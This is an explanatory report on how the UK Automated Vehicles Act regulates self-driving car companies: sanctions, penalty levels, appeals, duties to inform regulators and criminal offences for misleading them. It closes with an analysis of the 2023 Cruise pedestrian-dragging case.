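The Law Commissions originally proposed that the regulator could order a company to update its software, keep its maps current or communicate better with users. Of 65 respondents, 51 agreed and one disagreed, but developers objected to the regulator choosing the technical solution. Five AI gave the example of a car that hesitates when merging into a lane. The regulator might order a software update when improved sensors would work better, and the update might break something else. Oxbotica doubted that the regulator would have the expertise to choose.

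The Law Commissions accepted this and recommended that orders on technical matters specify only the result. When a company had to communicate with users, the regulator could be more specific, even requiring particular words or symbols.

Section 34 of the AV Act allows a compliance notice to describe a result but does not require it to, so the regulator could still order a particular software change. A company that objected would have to persuade the regulator or appeal.

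### When the operator is to blame

When a NUIC operator oversees a journey, ministers cannot issue the ASDE with a compliance, redress or penalty notice for an infraction that appears to have been "wholly caused" by the operator's failure to meet a licensing requirement. They can sanction the operator instead.

If an operator neglects a licensing duty to clean a robotaxi's sensors and the car runs a red light, the ASDE might escape a penalty. But the ASDE could still be penalised if the car should have detected the dirty sensors and refused to drive, because the operator would not have wholly caused the infraction.

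Parliament did not extend this exception to section 8, so ministers could vary, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation even if the operator was entirely at fault. The exception also does not cover private owners. If an owner fails to install an update and the car then speeds, the ASDE has no automatic protection, though ministers may decide not to sanction it.

### Notice and appeals

Before imposing a sanction, ministers must normally tell the company what they intend to do and why, and consider its response. Schedule 1 of the AV Act makes an exception for urgent suspensions and temporary variations, which can take effect immediately. Ministers must then consider the company's response as soon as reasonably practicable. They can also charge a company the reasonable cost of investigating it and issuing a notice, if they warned it beforehand that they might.

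Appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal, unless procedural rules send them to the Upper Tribunal. A company can argue that:

- the breach or infraction did not happen
- the action, deadline or sum demanded is unreasonable
- an operator wholly caused the infraction
- ministers did not follow the correct procedure

The tribunal can cancel a notice, send it back for ministers to reconsider, or change the size of a penalty. It can also suspend a notice during the appeal.

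An ASDE can appeal on similar grounds against losing its authorisation, including that the decision was unreasonable, but it cannot rely on an operator's fault as a separate ground. Schedule 1 gives the tribunal no express power to restore an authorisation while it considers the case, so a company that wins its appeal may still have had its vehicles off the road for months.

Ministers may later let traffic commissioners, who license bus and lorry operators, issue the three types of notice or review them before an appeal.

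### How large a penalty could be

Section 36 requires ministers to set a maximum penalty in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. They had not yet chosen one. The Department for Transport has described three approaches used in other laws:

- a percentage of turnover, such as the 10% maximum in the Gas Act 1986
- a fixed sum, such as the £2 million maximum for a single breach of certain information requirements in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006
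- a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, such as the £17.5 million or 4% in the Data Protection Act 2018

The choice would affect small and large companies very differently:

| Company's annual turnover | Maximum at 10% of turnover | Maximum at £17.5 million or 4%, whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|
| £10 million | £1 million | £17.5 million |
| £100 million | £10 million | £17.5 million |
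| £1 billion | £100 million | £40 million |

Under the data protection rule, the maximum fine is £17.5 million until a company's turnover passes £437.5 million, after which it is 4% of turnover. A start-up with a turnover of £10 million could in theory be fined more than its annual income, although it could appeal against an unreasonable sum. The 10% rule would set a lower maximum for small developers and a higher one for the multinationals that worried the RAC Foundation.

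Ministers must also decide whether to count worldwide or only UK turnover. A company with a turnover of £1 billion worldwide but £100 million in the UK would face a maximum penalty of £40 million if worldwide turnover counted and £17.5 million if only UK turnover did. The Act allows ministers to include the turnover of connected companies, which would stop a large manufacturer from reducing its maximum penalty by making a small subsidiary the ASDE.

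A single software fault could cause hundreds of infractions, and the Act lets one notice cover several of them. The Law Commissions suggested that a fixed maximum could apply either to each violation or to a series of related ones. If a faulty update were installed across a whole fleet, that choice could affect the total penalty more than the percentage does.

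## What companies must tell regulators, and the offences for misleading them

A company knows far more about its self-driving car than a regulator can learn by watching it on the road, including how often it failed in simulation, what the latest update changed, and how often staff had to help it remotely. The company also writes the safety case that supports its application for authorisation. The Law Commissions described how it could abuse this position by misreporting test results, suppressing poor ones, or installing a "defeat device" that makes a system respond differently in tests than in real life. They recommended making such conduct criminal.

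### Why existing law was not enough

The Law Commissions reviewed the existing offences of corporate manslaughter and fraud, along with those in health and safety law, and found gaps, particularly where nobody had died. They gave six reasons for creating new offences:

- to deter companies from compromising safety for a competitive advantage
- to fill the gaps in existing offences
- to involve senior managers actively in safety
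- to avoid a "radical asymmetry" with human drivers, whom courts frequently imprison for causing death or serious injury
- to counterbalance the company's advantage in information
- to allocate moral blame for serious wrongdoing

Unlike a death caused by a human driver, a death caused by a self-driving car would normally lead only to regulatory sanctions. The Law Commissions accepted this, but saw a moral case for criminal liability if the company's wrongdoing led to the death.

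Of 73 consultees, 49 agreed with the proposed offences, 23 gave other answers and one disagreed. Oxbotica opposed every part of the proposals, arguing that criminal sanctions were "not practicable" for automated vehicles. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the industry's trade association, accepted that offences might be necessary but wanted to reserve them for extreme behaviour. The Bar Council preferred to borrow the stricter elements of offences in comparable industries, because the technology was new and many people would be apprehensive about it. The Law Commissions acknowledged that harsh penalties might encourage managers to cover up wrongdoing.

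### Powers to obtain information

Under the AV Act, ministers can send an ASDE or NUIC operator an information notice, which specifies what the company must provide and by when. The notice can also specify the form, so the regulator could, for example, ask for a summary of an extremely large database. An interview notice requires the company to provide someone to answer questions. That person must do, or have done, paid work for the company, but can live abroad and attend online.

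Ministers can use these notices to check whether a company is meeting its requirements, investigate a traffic infraction or a suspected offence, or find out whether a vehicle still passes the self-driving test. They can also use them to help an overseas regulator that has asked for information.

If a company does not comply, or seems unlikely to, ministers can ask a justice of the peace, or a sheriff in Scotland, for a warrant to search its premises. They can also seek a warrant when a case is too urgent for a notice, such as after a serious collision. Searchers can operate computers, and can remove documents or equipment only if a copy would not be enough. They may use reasonable force to enter and search, but not to make staff help them. The Department for Transport hopes to resolve investigations through cooperation and notices, and to use warrants only if necessary.

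A company that loses its authorisation must still answer for the period when it was responsible for the vehicle. The AV Act also gives some protection to people who respond to notices. For example, prosecutors could not normally use an engineer's admission of a careless mistake to convict that engineer of manslaughter, but they could use the engineer's answers in a prosecution for giving false information or withholding it.

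### What the offences cover

Section 24 of the AV Act contains the main offences. A person commits one by:

- giving ministers false or misleading information that is relevant to safety, even if nobody required it
- failing to provide safety information that a regulatory requirement or an information notice demands
- destroying, suppressing or altering such required information to prevent ministers from receiving an accurate account

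Only a current or aspiring ASDE or NUIC operator can commit the first two offences, but anyone can commit the third, including a junior employee. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and an unlimited fine, though a company can only be fined.

Section 20 makes it an offence to ignore a notice or answer it falsely, whether or not the information concerns safety. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Individuals named in a notice can also commit this offence if they refuse to answer without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly or recklessly give a false answer.

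The table compares these sections with recommendation 65 of the joint report, which set out six offences.

| Recommendation 65 | AV Act | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Offence A: an ASDE gives false safety information, or leaves some out, when seeking authorisation | Section 24 | Leaving information out is an offence only if a requirement or notice demanded it |
| Offence B: an operator does the same when seeking a licence | Section 24 | As for Offence A |
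| Offence C: either company gives a false or incomplete answer to a regulator's request about safety | Sections 20 and 24 | Section 20 also covers information unrelated to safety |
| Offence D: a senior manager consents to or connives in the company's offence | Section 27 | Covers managers of whichever activity the information concerns, rather than only safety managers and those running the company |
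| Offence E: the person who signed the safety case or response did not take proper precautions | Section 26 | Liability depends on a formal nomination, rather than a signature |
| Offence F: an aggravated offence after death or serious injury | Section 25 | Adds a defence if the original offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk |
| No equivalent | Sections 20 and 24 | Anyone who deliberately destroys, suppresses or alters required information commits an offence |

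The change to Offence A could matter most in practice. The Law Commissions' version would have required applicants to work out for themselves what was relevant to safety and disclose it. The Act lets them leave out any information that nobody has required, provided the omission does not make the rest of the application misleading. How much they must disclose therefore depends on regulations that ministers have not yet made.

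### What the prosecution and the company must prove

The prosecution does not have to prove that the company knew its information was false. Under the AV Act, the company has a due diligence defence if it proves that it took every reasonable step to prevent the offence. Suppose a spreadsheet error halves the number of failed braking tests reported in a safety case. The company could be guilty even if nobody had noticed the error, unless it could show that it had a sound system for checking its figures.

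Several industry consultees thought the prosecution should have to prove knowledge or intent. The SMMT and Mills & Reeve pointed to a compromise in medicines law, under which a company only has to produce enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Law Commissions rejected this because the company, unlike the prosecution, knows what precautions it took. Under their scheme, the company must prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. The defence is not available for destroying or suppressing information, an offence for which the prosecution must prove intent.

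Consultees also complained that "safety-relevant information" was vague. P3 Mobility thought it unjust to prosecute firms when the requirements were unclear, and the SMMT noted that drug companies have extensive guidance on similar offences. The Law Commissions agreed that regulators should publish guidance, which a court could take into account, but thought any list in the statute would soon be outdated.

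Parliament added a test under which information is relevant if it would affect "a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. This should exclude trivial errors, but it does not specify how much the observer knows about engineering. A slight rise in sensor faults, for example, might change a specialist's assessment but not a layperson's.

A company might also disclose a bad test result but bury it in thousands of pages. Of 67 consultees, 50 fully supported a duty to present information clearly, but the Law Commissions decided not to make poor presentation a crime. They thought it would be too tempting, after a crash, to say that the company should have emphasised the one risk that had materialised rather than the hundred that had not. They expected the regulator to reject a badly organised safety case instead. Information notices may give the regulator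 a stronger remedy. If a notice specifies a clear summary and the company sends a mass of raw data, it has arguably failed to provide the information "as required", which is an offence under section 20.

### Whether a company must volunteer bad news

The law firms Burges Salmon and BLM argued that companies should have to keep the regulator informed throughout a vehicle's life, because its software will keep changing. Mobileye, which develops driving technology, worried that regulators might later judge information misleading because of facts that nobody knew when the company submitted it.

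The Law Commissions decided against a continuing duty to disclose information. They thought it would be hard to say when a company's suspicion had become knowledge it should disclose, and that regulators might receive the information in an unstructured way. Instead, they expected the regulator to ask questions at regular intervals, including general ones such as whether the company knew of any other safety concerns. A company that hid a problem when asked would commit an offence.

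The AV Act contains no general duty to volunteer information, but ministers can create one. Section 14 lets them require companies to collect and share information, and withholding safety information required under that section is an offence under section 24. In addition to companies' regular reports on traffic infractions, the Department for Transport expects NUIC operators to notify the regulator of incidents. Those duties would cover events on the road, so if an engineer found a dangerous fault in simulation before it caused an incident, the company might not have to report it until the regulator asked, unless ministers wrote the requirement more broadly.

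False statements to foreign authorities raise a similar problem, because a vehicle may arrive in Britain with an approval granted abroad. The Law Commissions considered a manufacturer that falsely told the Dutch authority it had carried out tests, and thought the Dutch should deal with that lie. The British authority could protect itself by asking the manufacturer to confirm that everything it had told the Dutch was correct and complete, and a false confirmation would be an offence in Britain. Section 24 likewise applies only to information for British ministers, so this protection depends on the regulator asking for that confirmation.

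### Managers and the nominated individual

The Law Commissions first proposed to copy health and safety law, which makes directors and similar officers liable for offences that happen with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Developers objected that this would make the wrong people liable. Five AI said that a chief financial officer or company secretary would not know enough to judge safety. Wayve said that some of a company's most senior people are technical leads with no direct managerial responsibility, so the definition might not cover them.

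The final recommendation covered more people but required more serious fault. It applied to anyone with a significant role in running the company or managing its safety process, but only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. Connivance includes knowing about an offence and saying nothing, or deliberately avoiding finding out about it. Parliament kept this approach. A finance director who never read the safety case would not be liable, but a head of testing who suspected that the figures were false and chose not to check them might be.

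The Law Commissions also wanted one person to take active responsibility for the accuracy of what the company submits. Under section 26, if the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the nominated individual also commits it unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The justification for this burden of proof is that the individual knows what checks they made and can record them before signing. California similarly requires whoever completes a manufacturer's application to deploy automated vehicles to certify its contents under penalty of perjury.

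The company's own defence does not protect the nominated individual. A company with good checking procedures could be acquitted while the individual who failed to follow them was convicted. Nobody can be nominated without their consent, and regulations must specify when a nomination ends. The Act allows ministers to require a nomination but does not oblige them to. The Department for Transport expects each company to nominate a senior person.

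Some consultees wanted junior staff to be liable too. FirstGroup suggested covering anyone who acted deliberately and without coercion. The Law Commissions replied that an employee who lies for gain already commits fraud, and that those who merely go along with wrongdoing may be afraid of losing their jobs. Parliament did not make passive employees liable, but its offence of destroying or suppressing information applies to staff at any level.

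### When someone dies or suffers serious injury

An offence under section 24 can become an aggravated offence under section 25, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The prosecution must show that proper disclosure would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident. An incident of that kind must then have killed or seriously injured someone while the self-driving feature was engaged.

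The Law Commissions gave the example of a company that hides two tests, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian, in which its sensors worked poorly at night. If the same problem later causes the car to hit a tree at night and kill its occupants, the offence should be aggravated, even though neither test involved a tree. A death in daylight should not aggravate the offence, even if the regulator would not have authorised the car if it had known about the tests. Section 25 does not define a "kind" of incident, so courts will have to decide how closely the hidden risk must match the crash.

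Mobileye and Five AI objected to punishing a company more severely for a result that might be due to chance. The Bar Council agreed that this was irrational, but called it "part of our natural human moral compass". The Bar Council and Kennedys Law preferred to reflect the outcome in the sentence. The Law Commissions wanted the death to form part of the charge, so that the victim would be central to the trial. They also feared that prosecutors would otherwise come under pressure to use manslaughter or, in Scotland, culpable homicide, which they considered too general and uncertain.

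The Law Commissions left the maximum penalties to the government, but compared the aggravated offence to causing death by dangerous driving, which then carried up to 14 years in prison. Parliament raised that maximum to life in 2022 but set 14 years for the aggravated offence in section 25, so a human driver who causes death by dangerous driving can still face a longer sentence than someone convicted under that section.

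It is also not entirely clear that managers can commit the aggravated offence in section 25, because sections 26 and 27 mention only sections 20 and 24. The Department for Transport's 2025 call for evidence treats managers and nominated individuals as potentially liable under section 25. This reading is plausible, since a manager who "also commits" the section 24 offence appears to meet the first condition of section 25.

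### Who prosecutes

The Law Commissions recommended that either the regulator or the Crown Prosecution Service should prosecute in England and Wales. The regulator would understand the technology better but might be too close to events, especially if the company criticised the regulator in its defence. In Scotland, where regulators cannot prosecute, the Procurator Fiscal or the Lord Advocate would bring the case. Sections 20 to 27 of the Act do not name a prosecutor.

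The regulator and prosecutors will need to coordinate, because section 36 prevents a company from receiving both a civil penalty and a conviction under section 24 or 25 for the same conduct. If the regulator imposed a penalty and more serious evidence emerged later, prosecutors could not charge the company unless the penalty was cancelled or overturned.

### The Cruise case

British courts have not yet applied these offences, but a case in San Francisco shows the kind of conduct they might cover. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, an American robotaxi company. The car ran her over and stopped. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024), the car failed to detect that she was underneath and tried to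 pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in a video call the next morning. They did not mention the dragging, and although they tried to show a video of it, technical problems stopped that part from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video later that day, then filed a written report that left out the dragging, as did a second report on 11 October. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024).

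State regulators also received incomplete accounts. In a statement filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), which regulates passenger services, a member of its staff recalled a call on 3 October in which Cruise said the car had "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance" but did not mention the dragging. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). In its suspension order, the DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the manoeuvre at a meeting on 3 October. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the department the full video.

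Cruise paid NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also paid the California Public Utilities Commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, it paid a $500,000 criminal fine and would avoid trial if it kept to the terms.

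If an authorised company did the same in Britain, its written reports would probably fall under the first offence in section 24. An account that describes a collision but omits the dragging is misleading, and a reasonable observer would think less of a car that cannot tell when someone is underneath it. Unlike the American charge, the offence would not require prosecutors to prove intent. The company might argue that its information as a whole was not misleading, because the regulator also had the video. The counterargument is that a regulator should be able to rely on a written report without checking it against a recording.

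A misleading phone call could also be an offence under section 24, which is not limited to written information. But the information must go to ministers or an agency acting for them, so the section would not cover a false account given only to Transport for London.

A British company that said nothing might be in a better position than one that gave a partial account. A standing federal order required Cruise to file reports that included a description of what happened after the crash. Unless British regulations contain a similar requirement, a company that stayed silent would not commit an offence under section 24 until it failed to answer an information notice.

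The aggravated offence would probably not cover the pedestrian's injuries, because the misleading reports came after them. Section 25 concerns information that would have revealed the risk of an incident that then happened. It could apply if the company had hidden earlier evidence that its cars could not detect people underneath them, but neither the consent order nor the prosecutors' announcement alleges this.

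It could also apply to a later victim. Cruise kept its driverless permits for three weeks after the first misleading report. If a British company's car dragged a second person in a similar period, prosecutors could argue that an honest report would have revealed the danger. The company would then have to prove that its offence no longer had a significant effect on the risk, perhaps because the regulator already had the video and could have suspended the cars.
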